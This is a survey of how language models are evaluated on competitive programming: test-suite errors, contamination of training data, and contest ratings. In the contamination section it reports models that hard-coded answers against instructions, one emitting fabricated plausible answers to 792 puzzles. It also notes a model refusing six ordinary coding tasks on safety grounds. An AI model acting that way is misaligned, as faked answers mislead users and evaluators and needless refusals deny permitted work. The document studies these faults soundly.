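These values of g may be too high for some of the suites. On their own sample of problems, He and colleagues found that their HardTests suite rejected 7% of correct human programs, not 25.8%. After Shi and colleagues removed illegal inputs from all the suites and used their own improved checkers, the CodeContests tests rejected only about 1% of correct programs but accepted 24% of wrong ones on problems with one right answer. f may be higher partly because illegal inputs make wrong programs fail too, which hides how little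 the legal tests catch. Shi and colleagues saw a slight effect of this kind when they improved only the validators for CodeContests+.

The second *AutoCode* experiment used 720 recent Codeforces problems, including the interactive ones that earlier sets leave out. Different language models had written 33 programs for each problem, about a quarter of them correct. The tests accepted 1.3% of wrong programs and rejected 1.2% of correct ones, and for 85.6% of the problems they gave the same verdict as Codeforces on every program. Errors this small would hardly affect a success rate. The team wrote these tests with GPT-5, a stronger model than the o3 used for the earlier ones, so the improvement does not come only from the choice of problems. There are no comparable results for the other suites on these problems because their test-making code was not public.

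### Trying to break accepted programs

Test generators write tests for a problem without seeing the programs they will test. Shi and colleagues built CodeHacker to attack one program at a time, as Codeforces contestants do when they hack each other's solutions. It reads the program, runs it on small inputs to check suspected faults, and then writes a generator for an input that should break it. An attack counts only if the input is legal and a known correct solution handles it.

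They tried this on 2,000 problems from CodeContests+, half of which needed a special checker. With the new inputs, the share of wrong programs that the tests accepted fell from 14.3% to 3.7% on ordinary problems and from 16.0% to 4.0% on those that needed a checker. Experts inspected 600 of the new inputs and found all of them legal.

Rescoring five model configurations lowered their success rates by 1.7 to 3.5 points. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 83.3% to 81.6%, and Qwen3-32B, running without extended reasoning, fell from 51.0% to 47.5%. For each configuration, 5% to 9% of the wrong programs had passed the original tests, so here the weakest model gained the most from weak tests, as the formula predicts. Shi and colleagues point out that GPT-5 Mini overtook Gemini 3.0 Flash, but the gap was only 0.2 points both before and after rescoring, so the change in order is almost no evidence of which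 is better.

Other researchers have tested whether models can find faults in programs. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used two sets of such tests. One of them, UOJ-Bench, contains only faulty programs, all real submissions to a Chinese site called the Universal Online Judge. The standard tests caught 479 of the programs, while the other 1,046 passed until another user found an input that broke them. Because a model that calls every program wrong would get a perfect score for its verdicts, the useful measure is how often it finds a breaking input. Claude Opus 4.8 did this for 67% of the 1,046 harder cases.

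Deng and colleagues built USACO-Judge to include correct programs as well. It has 900 programs, a third of them accepted, for 39 problems from the 2026 contests of the USA Computing Olympiad. Five language models and five human programmers wrote the programs. The contest publishes its tests but not its validators or checkers, so experienced programmers wrote a validator for every problem and a checker for the six that needed one. They then reran every program and kept only those that got their original scores again.

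### The official judge or local tests

The official judge usually has the better tests, because experienced problem setters write them and contestants' hacks can add to them. This is why LiveCodeBench Pro and CodeElo, another benchmark built on Codeforces problems, rely on outside judges. The LiveCodeBench Pro paper calls good tests notoriously hard to build and lists the lack of its own test generator as a limitation.

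Official tests also miss faults. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) checked 20,375 human-written programs that AtCoder had accepted on 106 problems. They gave a coding agent (a language model that can write and run programs) each problem statement and one correct solution, but not the official tests or the programs to be checked. The agent's tests showed that 589 of the accepted programs (2.9%) were wrong. Four more agents brought the total to 906 (4.4%). These are shares of accepted programs, so they are not values of f.

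Claiming that the official judge is wrong requires strong evidence, and Xie and colleagues discarded many of their first findings. They had determined the expected output by comparing eight accepted solutions. When they compared a larger group of 80, the majority output matched that of the program they had marked wrong in 125 cases, 123 of them on a single problem. They also dropped 1,094 programs that failed only on illegal inputs. Human reviewers checked 203 of the remaining findings and overturned none.

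Even so, the official tests were better than any one agent's. They caught 93.6% of the programs with logical errors that AtCoder had rejected, compared with 91.9% to 93.2% for the agents' tests. Random tests of the same size did much worse.

The official judge has practical drawbacks. *AetherCode* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that Codeforces forbids automated programs on its judging pages and limits how often anyone can submit. Shi and colleagues argue that researchers should never send automated tests to public judges, because the load slows the judges down for human contestants. An official judge also rarely reveals which input a program failed on, so a tester can't easily tell whether a rejection was fair.

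Local tests avoid all of this. Anyone can run them any number of times and examine every failure, and another group can repeat the experiment exactly. However, errors in the tests cause errors in the scores of every group that uses those tests.

AetherCode, a set of 456 contest problems, shows how much work good local tests take. Wang and colleagues collected over 30,000 human solutions, with at least 5 right and 20 wrong ones per problem. Automatically made tests, with validators that people had corrected, passed all the right programs and caught 89.9% of the wrong ones. The team then hired 67 experienced competitive programmers to write tests that would break the rest. The final tests classify every collected program correctly. But because the experts designed their tests to catch those particular programs, the tests may miss a new model's mistakes if none of the collected programs contained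 them.

The official judge seems better for a small number of final scores, where its rules allow it. Local tests make more sense for frequent testing, especially if someone has first measured their f and g against official verdicts.

### LiveCodeBench's own tests

The leading models score about 90% on LiveCodeBench, which uses local tests. These tests are probably better than most. In *CodeContests+*, Wang and colleagues say they have good coverage because experts wrote some of them for particular problems. *AetherCode*, which has the same first author, rates them lower, grouping them with suites made by simple methods such as random changes to existing inputs. LiveCodeBench also has no special checkers.

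Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026), in *GVS5H*, found two faults in the grader, each of which made it reject correct programs. It had a bug in how it read input, and it stored only one answer for problems that have several correct ones. They fixed both faults and ran models on the 100 most recent hard problems.

With the corrected grader, Claude Fable 5 averaged 90.4% over five runs. Nine of its 500 replies contained no code, six because it refused the task on safety grounds. Leaving out those nine raises the score to 92.1%. Claude Opus 5 solved 95 of the 100 problems when several copies of it worked together, so at most five problems can still have tests that reject every correct program. Such tests can therefore account for at most about half of the 9.6 points Fable 5 lost. Most of the rest must be due to wrong or missing programs.

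The original grader probably explains more of the gap on the full test. Claude Fable 5.1 leads the Vals AI table with 90.52% on that test. Fable 5 scored almost the same, 90.4%, on the hard problems alone, although the full test also includes easy and medium problems that strong models nearly always solve. If a third of the problems are hard, a model that solves 90.4% of those and 98% of the rest would score about 95.5% overall. On that estimate, the grading or the testing conditions account for roughly half of the 9.5 points that Fable 5.1 missed. The estimate is rough because the two groups used different versions of the model and possibly different settings.

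## Problems the model has already seen

When a model's program gets an "Accepted" verdict by passing the tests, the model may have worked out the solution, or it may have trained on a web page that gave the problem and its answer. Researchers call it contamination when test problems or their solutions appear in the training data. The HumanEval problems were new in 2021 but have been public ever since, so later models may well have trained on them.

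Contamination differs from memorization, which *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) uses to mean that a model can reproduce training text exactly or almost exactly. A model may do better on a problem it has seen without being able to reproduce any of it.

### Forms of contamination

Training data can overlap with a test problem to different degrees. For *Missing Number*, the data might contain the judge's exact statement with an accepted program, a paraphrase such as the version on the teaching site Jutge, or a different task that the same algorithm solves. For example, a shopkeeper who knows the total price of her stock and the price of everything still on the shelves can find the price of a stolen item by subtraction, using nearly the same program.

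A test can also enter training data after its release. People post solutions and explanations, and developers use models to write many similar exercises for training the next model. *AlgoBench* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) notes that this also happens to sets of recent contest problems.

In 2024, Jain and colleagues, who built LiveCodeBench, found a possible sign of such training. Models without instruction tuning did about as well on HumanEval+ as on LiveCodeBench's easy problems, but many open instruction-tuned models did much better on HumanEval+. For example, a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ and 26.3% on the easy contest problems. The instruction tuning may have included material modelled on HumanEval, or just many short functions.

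### When recall is knowledge

Contestants practise on old problems so that they will recognise the ideas in new ones. Nobody calls it cheating when a contestant remembers the fast Fourier transform and sees that it fits a problem, and it would be odd to hold models to a stricter standard.

A success rate on 164 problems is interesting mainly as evidence of how well a model solves other problems. It therefore matters whether the model has remembered an algorithm, which it can use elsewhere, or only the answer to problem 57.

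Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, tested this on Olmo 3, an open model whose training data is public. They trained it further on half of a set of MBPP problems, using either exact copies or reworked versions that need the same solution. They measured its success rate on that half, on the other half and on HumanEval.

| Extra training | MBPP, trained half | MBPP, other half | HumanEval |
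|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Reworked versions | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

Training on the exact copies mostly taught the model the answers to those problems. The reworked versions taught it less about those problems but seem to have improved its programming more generally. The standard errors are three to four points, so only the larger differences are informative. On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, extra training raised scores by about 20 points on both trained and untrained puzzles but did not raise them on a related set. This suggests that a model can learn the style of a test without learning much else, but the evidence is weak because Olmo 3 scored very close to chance on the related set.

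Another way to separate the two kinds of recall is to alter a familiar problem so that the old solution fails. Suppose a program must answer many questions about the sum of some stretch of a list. The usual solution stores running totals, so each answer takes one subtraction. If the list also changes between questions, the program has to rebuild the totals each time. With 200,000 numbers and 200,000 changes, that can take 40 billion steps, so the solver needs a segment tree instead.

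Song and colleagues built 598 such variants from 300 contest problems and ran seven models on some of them. The five older models averaged 85.1% on the originals and 53.6% on the variants, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 fell by a similar amount. Many of the variants are harder than the originals, and human contestants would probably do worse on them too, so the drop does not measure contamination. The wrong programs are more informative, since reusing the original problem's algorithm and choosing one that was too slow were much more common faults than ordinary coding mistakes. Showing GPT-4o the original problem made it reuse the original algorithm more often.

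Some people argue that it doesn't matter whether a model has already seen a problem if developers can train models on every common task. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that this is a legitimate goal, but reply that anyone who relies on it should say so. The argument seems right for someone who wants a function to flatten a nested list, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how a model will do on a problem that nobody has posed before.

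### The arithmetic of a contaminated score

Suppose a model saw 40% of a test's problems in training and solves 90% of those, but only 50% of the rest. It scores 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50% = 66%. If the seen problems are as hard as the others, it would have scored 50% without contamination, so its score is 16 points too high. Another model that saw none of the problems and scores 60% would rank lower despite being better at solving new problems.

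The seen problems are often easier, though, because easy problems are copied more widely. If the model would have solved 70% of them without exposure, its clean score would be 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 50% = 58%, and contamination would account for only 8 of the 16 points. In general, the inflation is the share of problems seen times the increase in the success rate on those problems caused by seeing them. A strong model has less to gain. For example, if it would have solved 85% of the seen problems without exposure and now solves 90%, the same 40% share adds two points.

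The number of copies of a question in the training text also matters. In an experiment called Hubble, researchers trained one model on text that included test questions with their answers, and a second model on the same text without them. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) reanalysed the results for a model with 8 billion parameters. One copy of a question raised accuracy on it by about 1 point, four copies by 7.5, sixteen by 21 and 256 by 40. The questions had short answers and were not programming problems, but the results suggest that a single copy in a huge collection of text may have little effect on accuracy.

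### Searching the training data

When the training data is public, researchers can search it for test problems. In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) searched two large public training datasets, the Pile and the Stack, for the reference solutions to HumanEval and MBPP. They compared each solution with every stretch of code of the same length, counting how many characters differed. They then passed the 500 closest matches to Dolos, a plagiarism detector for student programs that ignores variable names and compares structure. They counted a problem as seen if either comparison gave a perfect score.

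By this measure, 18.9% of HumanEval and 20.8% of MBPP were in the Stack, even though its makers had filtered out exact text matches. The figures for the Pile were 12.2% and 3.6%. Riddell and colleagues then removed the seen problems and recalculated the scores of models trained on each collection.

| Model and its training data | HumanEval, all | HumanEval, unseen | MBPP, all | MBPP, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
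| StarCoderBase, the Stack | 30.5% | 22.6% | 41.6% | 33.8% |
| Pythia, the Pile | 9.8% | 4.2% | 17.8% | 17.0% |
| CodeGen-NL, the Pile | 14.6% | 8.3% | 19.6% | 18.4% |

These drops could mean only that the removed problems were easy. Riddell and colleagues checked this for MBPP by comparing models trained on different collections. StarCoderBase, trained on the Stack, solved 71.2% of the 104 problems it had seen. CodeGen-NL, trained on the Pile, solved 11.5% of the same problems, against 19.6% of the whole set. The seen problems were therefore not easier for a model that had mostly not seen them, so StarCoderBase's loss of about eight points is a fair estimate of the inflation. The check doesn't work for HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 problems found in the Pile were also in the Stack.

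The method misses some overlap because it looks for only one stored solution per problem and searches only part of each collection. It also flags programs that merely look alike. For example, one reference solution counts the numbers in a list that are zero or more, and Dolos gave a perfect similarity score to an unrelated function that counts those that are zero or less. A match also doesn't guarantee success. One MBPP problem asks for "the closest smaller number than n", which is n − 1. Programs like this answer appeared at least ten times in StarCoderBase's training data, but the model still got the problem wrong.

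Other searches found far more overlap in MBPP. Dai and colleagues ran an automatic leakage detector, which flagged 65.4% of the test problems. They also found many by hand on public sites such as GeeksforGeeks, probably because the crowdworkers who wrote MBPP could use the internet. This shows that the problems were available to copy, but not that any particular model trained on them.

Spiesberger and colleagues searched about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training data for what they call semantic duplicates, examples that would teach a model to solve the test problem even if the wording is different. A language model judged the closest matches and found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of a set of Codeforces problems. The filters developers normally use would have caught few of them. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the duplicates found for the Codeforces set,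 and all the filters together removed 0.57% of those for MBPP.

| Search | What counts as a match | Share of MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Riddell and colleagues, the Pile | Same text or structure as the reference solution | 3.6% |
| Riddell and colleagues, the Stack | Same text or structure as the reference solution | 20.8% |
| Dai and colleagues | Flagged by a leakage detector | 65.4% |
| Spiesberger and colleagues, Olmo 3's data | Same task, a broader one, or the key idea | 100% |

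These figures don't contradict each other because they measure different things. Flattening a nested list is both an MBPP problem and a standard exercise, so it will always count as already seen under a broad definition.

*TRACER* (Di, Huang and Zhang, 2026) uses four grades, rather than a yes-or-no verdict, to describe how closely a training task matches a test problem. If the test problem is to find the largest number in a list, a training task with the same goal in different words is "functionally identical", and one that also requires the number's position is "nearly identical". Tasks with different goals but the same core method have "shared logic", and all others are "unrelated". TRACER rewrites both descriptions in a standard format, discards pairs whose meanings are far apart, and has a language model grade the rest. It then drops trivial tasks, such as adding up a list, which would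 otherwise have made up 19% of the overlap it reported.

Di and colleagues tested TRACER on 540 pairs they had graded by hand. Each pair combined a problem from HumanEval, MBPP or LiveCodeBench with a task from one of three collections used for extra training. TRACER found 91% of the overlapping pairs, and 93% of the pairs it flagged did overlap. Their adaptation of Riddell and colleagues' method found 57%, and 76% of the pairs it flagged overlapped. Part of that gap comes from counting "shared logic" as overlap, since two programs can share a method without looking alike.

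About half of the 540 pairs overlapped, but Di and colleagues had picked pairs that already looked similar, so this is not a contamination rate. They also did not measure how much overlap raises a model's score.

### Programs that return a remembered answer

Most developers don't publish their training data, so researchers also look for signs of memorization in what a model writes. Adikari and Herath (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks*, did this with 992 problems from Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles with single-number answers. They asked Gemini Flash 3, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 to write a Java program for each puzzle and told them not to hard-code known answers.

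Of the 7,593 programs that the models wrote under eight set-ups, 38.4% made no attempt to compute the answer. Adikari and Herath compared 1,843 hard-coded numbers in the programs with the published answers and found that 92 were right. The share that were right was 44.3% on the first 100 puzzles, which people have discussed online for about two decades, and 0.1% from puzzle 401 onwards.

The later puzzles are also harder, but that should matter little to a program that doesn't compute its answer. The models had most likely memorized the early answers and made up the later ones. In one set-up, GPT-5.4 mini answered 792 puzzles with a routine that turned each puzzle's number into a plausible-looking answer, and every answer was wrong.

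Remembered numbers explain only a small part of the models' success. Of the 900 correct answers, 771 came from programs that Adikari and Herath classed as genuine computation. The models may have recalled some of that code from memory, which Adikari and Herath's method cannot detect. A remembered number works only because each puzzle has a single answer, unlike a problem on an online judge.

### Date windows

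A simpler approach is to count only problems published after a model's training cutoff, since the model cannot have trained on them. This requires no access to the training data. LiveCodeBench supports it by dating its problems. If the developer has not published a cutoff, testers use the model's release date instead.

The same dates can be used to compare older and newer problems. In the table, the results for the first two models come from Jain and colleagues, and the GPT-4o results come from *Perish or Flourish?* (2026), a study of several programming languages.

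| Model | Comparison | Older problems | Newer problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek base model, 33 billion parameters | LeetCode problems from May and September 2023 | about 60% | about 0% |
| Codestral | LiveCodeBench before and after the start of February 2024 | 36.5% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o, writing Java | Before and after its cutoff | 52.0% | 32.8% |
| GPT-4o, writing Scala | Before and after its cutoff | 35.8% | 21.6% |

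The DeepSeek result is hard to explain without contamination, even though LiveCodeBench had only about 18 LeetCode problems a month, and DeepSeek's developers acknowledged the possibility. Codestral's drop is much smaller, and much of it may be due to chance. Scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly stable, and GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mistral Large and the Claude 3 models showed no drastic change on any site. In *Perish or Flourish?*, GPT-4o's scores in OCaml and Haskell were low throughout. There is less code in those languages to learn from, but low scores also have less room to fall.

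Roberts and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which both had a stated cutoff of September 2021, on Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023. They counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub. For problems from before the cutoff, the models' programs passed more tests when the problem appeared more often, even after allowing for difficulty. For later problems there was no such link. If popular problems were just easier for models, the link should have continued after the cutoff, so this is better evidence that the models had already seen the earlier problems than a drop in the average score.

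### What a drop after the cutoff proves

Scores can also be lower on newer problems because those problems are harder, as with o4-mini's drop on LiveCodeBench Pro. Zhang and Stadie found a similar effect outside programming when they asked five models to forecast events that were all settled after the models' cutoffs. Four still did significantly better on the earlier events, probably because models know more about the world close to their cutoff. A steady score over time does not rule out contamination either, because the newer problems may be easier.

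One way to separate contamination from rising difficulty is to compare the model with others that faced the same problems but have no cutoff near the date in question. If the problems became harder, the other models' scores should fall too. On 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-4o's advantage over the other models was 9.0 points larger for those from before its October 2023 cutoff than for later ones. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose cutoff was April 2024, the difference was 9.5 points. Neither model showed a significant jump at any other date tested. This is strong evidence of contamination in both models, but the comparison measures the effect near the cutoff, which may differ for older problems.

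Date windows have other weaknesses. Developers usually give cutoffs only to the month, and Jain and colleagues place GPT-4o's in November 2023 instead of October. OpenAI also acknowledged training GPT-4 on a small amount of data from after its cutoff. A new contest problem may reuse an old idea, as the 76% figure for Codeforces suggests, though this helps human contestants too.

Newer models can also have training cutoffs later than a benchmark's last problem. LiveCodeBench's problems end in the first half of 2025, but GPT-5.5's training data runs to December 2025 and Claude Opus 4.7's to January 2026, so the set has no problems from after either model's cutoff.

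Keeping problems private avoids some of this. Dai and colleagues replaced six MHPP problems that their checks had flagged, and kept the tests and solutions on their own server. Researchers send in a model's programs and get back only a report. But a private benchmark is harder for outsiders to check, and the developer of a commercial model still receives the problem statements whenever someone runs the benchmark through its service.

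Testing a model before the problems become public, as Ficek and colleagues did with the IOI 2026 problems, gives the clearest result. But a model released a year later may have already seen those problems, so the same test would no longer be a fair comparison. Song and colleagues' method can produce new variants whenever a tester needs them, although about half of their 1,212 candidates failed the quality checks.

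### How much contamination inflates current scores

In the best-controlled comparisons of models from 2023 and 2024, success rates were inflated by about eight or nine points. These comparisons covered StarCoderBase on MBPP, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on LiveCodeBench problems from just before the training cutoff. If half of a test's problems came from before the cutoff, a nine-point gain on those problems would raise the overall score by about 4.5 points. Some models, such as DeepSeek's on LeetCode, gained far more.

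The evidence on newer models is thinner. Zhang and Stadie found a significant jump for GPT-5.5 at its own cutoff, but this was on forecasting questions. They found none for several other recent models, though their test would have missed small effects. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) reports that rewriting LiveCodeBench problems lowered a Claude model's score on problems from September 2024 to January 2025 but hardly changed its score on problems from the following months. This is consistent with contamination of the older problems but doesn't show how much contamination raises the full score.

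Contamination is unlikely to be the main reason the best models now score so highly. Claude Opus 5.5 solved most of the contest problems published after its training, and Ficek and colleagues' system outscored the human contestants on problems that were still unpublished. Models this strong would probably solve nearly all of HumanEval without having seen it, so contamination can add little to their scores there. Even a small increase could exceed the one- or two-point gaps between leading models on older sets.

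Small models can gain much more than large ones from having seen a problem before, so a small model's high score on an old public set is weak evidence of ability unless the model also does well on new problems. Low scores are more trustworthy. The problems in *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* all predate the training cutoffs of the two models tested, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the scores mix memory with reasoning. Both models did badly on hard dynamic programming even though they may have seen the solutions.

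## Ratings and contest placings compared with human programmers

A success rate does not show how a model compares with people. A model that solves 40% of a set of contest problems may be ahead of most human contestants or behind nearly all of them, depending on how hard the problems are. Contest sites have a similar difficulty comparing users who enter different contests, so they give everyone a rating. Researchers have used this method to rate models, and AI developers have also run their systems on the problems from live contests.

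### What a rating is

A rating is a number that predicts who will finish ahead of whom. Arpad Elo devised the best-known system for chess, and Codeforces adapted it for contests with hundreds or thousands of entrants. If contestants i and j have ratings r_i and r_j, the chance that i finishes ahead of j is

1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

The chance that one contestant beats another depends only on the difference between their ratings. It is 50% when the ratings are equal, 76% for a contestant rated 200 points higher, and 91%, or odds of ten to one, for one rated 400 points higher.

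A model starts without a rating, so testers estimate one from its place in a contest. They guess a rating, use the formula to find each opponent's chance of finishing ahead of the model, and add up these chances to get the expected number of opponents ahead of it. If this is larger than the actual number, the guess was too low, and they try a higher one.

Suppose a model enters a contest against four people rated 1200, 1600, 2000 and 2400.

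| Opponent's rating | Chance of beating a model rated 1800 | Chance of beating a model rated 2215 |
|---|---|---|
| 1200 | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| 1600 | 24.0% | 2.8% |
| 2000 | 76.0% | 22.5% |
| 2400 | 96.9% | 74.4% |
| Expected number ahead | 2.00 | 1.00 |

If two of the four finish ahead of the model, its rating for that contest is 1800. If only one does, it is about 2215. If none do, no rating fits, because the formula gives every opponent some chance of beating the model, however high its rating.

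The rating depends on the opponents as well as the model. If all four opponents were 400 points stronger and one of them still finished ahead of the model, the model's rating would be about 2615. The number of problems the model solved affects its rating only through its place in the ranking.

Speed and failed attempts also affect the ranking. Under ICPC rules, if two entrants solve the same number of problems, the one with the lower total time ranks higher. The total adds up the minutes from the start of the contest to each solution and the 20-minute penalties for rejected attempts. Suppose the model solves three problems after 30, 70 and 120 minutes, for a total of 220, and the person rated 2000 solves three with a total of 240. The model ranks higher, but if it had submitted two wrong programs before one of the right ones, its total would be 260 and it would rank lower. In the four-person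 contest, that could cut its rating from 2215 to 1800, although its pass@3 would be the same.

### CodeElo

Codeforces runs contests in four divisions, from Division 1, for people rated 1900 or more, to Division 4, for those rated up to 1400. Some contests combine the top two divisions. In *CODEELO*, Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025) rated 33 models on 54 contests held from May to November 2024. They left out contests only for Division 1 because most models failed even the easiest problems there.

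A bot submitted the models' C++ programs to Codeforces, which judged them with the official tests, checkers and time limits. Each model had up to eight attempts per problem and lost points for each failed attempt before a successful one. Quan and colleagues assumed that a model would answer within the first minute, so the model lost no points for time. They then placed it among the human entrants, found its rating for each contest and averaged the results. Their equation uses the model's rank instead of the number of people ahead of it, so a model in first place gets the rating of someone with one opponent ahead. In a large contest, this difference matters only for models ranked near the top.

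OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rating, 1578, ahead of about 89% of Codeforces users. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model that also reasons at length before answering, came second with 1261. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both solve more than 90% of HumanEval, but their ratings of 710 and 668 put them behind three quarters of the human users.

Unlike pass@k, the ratings take failed attempts into account. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B both solved 16.6% of the problems within eight attempts, but their ratings were 634 and 575. Qwen2.5-72B solved 9.3% of the problems at its first attempt and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 6.0%, so the Coder model was penalized for more failures. Quan and colleagues see this as an advantage of ratings. But a rating combines how many problems a model can solve with how many attempts it needs, and a reader can't separate the two without the success rates.

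Most models' ratings had a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points across contests. Weak models solve so few problems that solving one more can move them past hundreds of people. Averaging over 54 contests reduces the typical error to around 50 points, so o1-mini's lead is secure, but the 42-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o could easily be chance.

Human ratings are noisy too. According to Quan and colleagues, Codeforces moves a person's rating halfway towards their latest result after each contest, so the latest contest counts for half of the rating, the one before it for a quarter, and so on.

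### OpenAI's simulated contests

A month later, in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI reported much higher ratings for its newest models. Its researchers simulated 12 contests from December 2023 and 2024 that were open to Division 1 contestants and held after the models' training cutoff. They ran the full official tests on their own machines and allowed ten submissions per problem.

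OpenAI handled time differently from Quan and colleagues. Codeforces gives more points for faster solutions, and a model can work on every problem at once. To reduce this advantage, OpenAI gave the model the median score of people who solved the same problem after the same number of failed attempts. With enough processors, the model's real times would have given it a higher rating.

OpenAI then chose the rating that made the model's placings in the 12 contests most likely. (The paper prints the winning-chance formula without the "1 +", which would give two equal contestants a 100% chance each. The method recovered the known ratings of human contestants, so this is probably just a misprint.)

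| System | Rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 |
| o1-preview | 1258 |
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra training on programming | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the sample tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi, with its full method for choosing programs | 2214 |
| o3, early version | 2724 |

The three o1-ioi ratings are for the same model, and choosing more carefully which programs to submit added 407 points without further training. OpenAI estimated that o3 would be among the top 200 active contestants in the world, though the very best humans still solved more of the problems.

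The 2724 rating also depended on selecting among many programs. For each problem, o3 wrote 1,162 programs, and a scoring program OpenAI had trained ranked them. On one problem rated 2300, only six of the 1,162 were correct, so ten picked at random would have included a correct one about 5% of the time, but the scoring program ranked a correct one first.

The rating formula describes a contestant with a single number, which fits o3's results badly. A person rated 2724 should solve a problem rated 2000 about 98% of the time. In Codeforces Round 934, only one of o3's 1,162 programs solved a problem with that rating, and all of o3's submissions for it failed. In the same contest, 848 of its programs solved a problem rated 2400. Elsewhere it solved a problem rated 3300, which a person with its rating should solve about one time in 28. A problem's difficulty for people is only a rough guide to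 its difficulty for o3, so o3's rating depends partly on which problems came up.

Percentiles are even harder to compare than ratings. OpenAI placed GPT-4o's rating of 808 in the 11th percentile, but the same rating is in the 31st percentile in a table that Quan and colleagues made from public Codeforces data, presumably because the two groups counted different users.

### Ratings without a contest

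LiveCodeBench Pro rated models directly from their success on individual problems. Each problem counts as an opponent with its own difficulty rating, and solving it counts as a win. The model's rating is the one that best fits its wins and losses. For example, a model that solves 20 of 40 problems rated 2000 gets a rating of 2000, and one that solves 21 gets 2017. This method gave o4-mini an overall rating of 2116.

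Solving one more problem changes a fitted rating only slightly, but in a single contest it can move a model past hundreds of people. The fitted rating does not account for submission times, penalties or the strength of the other entrants. It is a success rate adjusted for difficulty, using difficulty ratings that come from human results. It predicts a model's place in a contest only if the model is as fast and as accurate on its first attempts as people with that rating.

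### How much the set-up matters

When DeepSeek released its R1 model, it reported a Codeforces rating of 2,029. A later DeepSeek report gave the same version 1,530. In Quan and colleagues' table, the first is ahead of 98% of Codeforces users and the second ahead of 87%. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, took this gap as their starting point and measured how far a rating moves with choices that reports often leave out. (Their Zheng is not the Zheng of LiveCodeBench Pro.)

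Researchers collected 79 Codeforces contests from February to September 2025 and kept the 37 for which they had an official solution and a way to check the answers to every problem. These contests contained 260 problems. Language models wrote most of the test inputs and the official solutions supplied the expected outputs, which gave 13,691 tests, or about 53 per problem. To find problems with several right answers, the researchers compared the outputs of three accepted programs, and where these differed, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a checker. They then tested five models (DeepSeek v3.1, Qwen3 235B, MiniMax-M2, Kimi K2 and o4-mini) on eight of the contests, two from each division.

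The first experiment tested how much the order of submissions changes a model's rating. Each model wrote three, six or nine programs per problem. The researchers calculated its rating twice, once as if it had submitted a correct program first and once as if it had submitted all its wrong programs before a correct one. The largest gap between the two ratings was 394 points, for Qwen3 235B in one Division 2 contest. The largest gap was 320 points for o4-mini, 284 for MiniMax-M2 and 236 for DeepSeek v3.1.

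The average gap was far smaller. For DeepSeek v3.1, it was 17 points with three programs per problem and 70 with nine, because more failures can come before the success when there are more programs. Submitting programs in the order the model wrote them will usually give a result between the two extremes. With only a few attempts per problem, the order therefore has little effect on an average over several contests, but it can have a large effect on the result of a single contest.

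In the second experiment, DeepSeek v3.1 was rated 2070 in Division 2 but 948 in Division 4, and Kimi K2 was rated about 2389 in Division 1 but 1501 in Division 4.

A model can do worst in the easiest contests, probably because many people solve nearly everything in them, so a single missed problem puts the model behind much of the field. Quan and colleagues found the opposite with the weaker models of 2024, most of which had their best ratings in Division 4. They concluded that models do best in contests that match their level. The strongest model they tested, o1-mini, did better in Division 3 than in harder or easier contests.

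The 1,122-point gap is the largest among the five models, and each average behind it comes from only two contests. DeepSeek v3.1's ratings in the two Division 2 contests were 2242 and 1898, so the averages are uncertain by hundreds of points. The true effect of the division is probably large, but smaller than 1,122 points.

The third experiment ran the same eight contests three times. MiniMax-M2 averaged 1832 in the first run, 1503 in the second and 1483 in the third, a range of 349 points. DeepSeek v3.1's average ranged from 1365 to 1580, while Kimi K2's stayed between 1919 and 1948. In one Division 1 contest, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another, and its ratings for that contest differed by 1348 points, which alone would change an eight-contest average by 169 points.

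Zheng, Dong and colleagues conclude that ratings can't be reliably compared directly unless testers fix and report these settings. This seems right for ratings from a few contests, but it is too pessimistic for an average over dozens of contests under one set-up, as in CodeElo, where the error is small enough to separate models a few hundred points apart. We also can't tell from the study which choice produced DeepSeek-R1's two ratings, and the study's tests may have accepted some wrong programs.

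### Where reported ratings stand

The table below lists some of the published ratings with the way each group obtained them.

| Model | Rating | How the testers obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 668 | Quan and colleagues: 54 contests, 8 attempts |
| GPT-4o | 808 | OpenAI: 12 contests, 10 attempts |
| o1-mini | 1578 | Quan and colleagues: 54 contests, 8 attempts |
| Kimi K2 | 1919 to 1948 | Zheng, Dong and colleagues: 8 contests, 3 attempts |
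| DeepSeek-R1 | 2029, later 1530 | DeepSeek's own reports |
| o4-mini, high effort | 2116 | LiveCodeBench Pro: fitted to single problems |
| o3, early version | 2724 | OpenAI: 12 contests, 10 attempts chosen from 1,162 programs |

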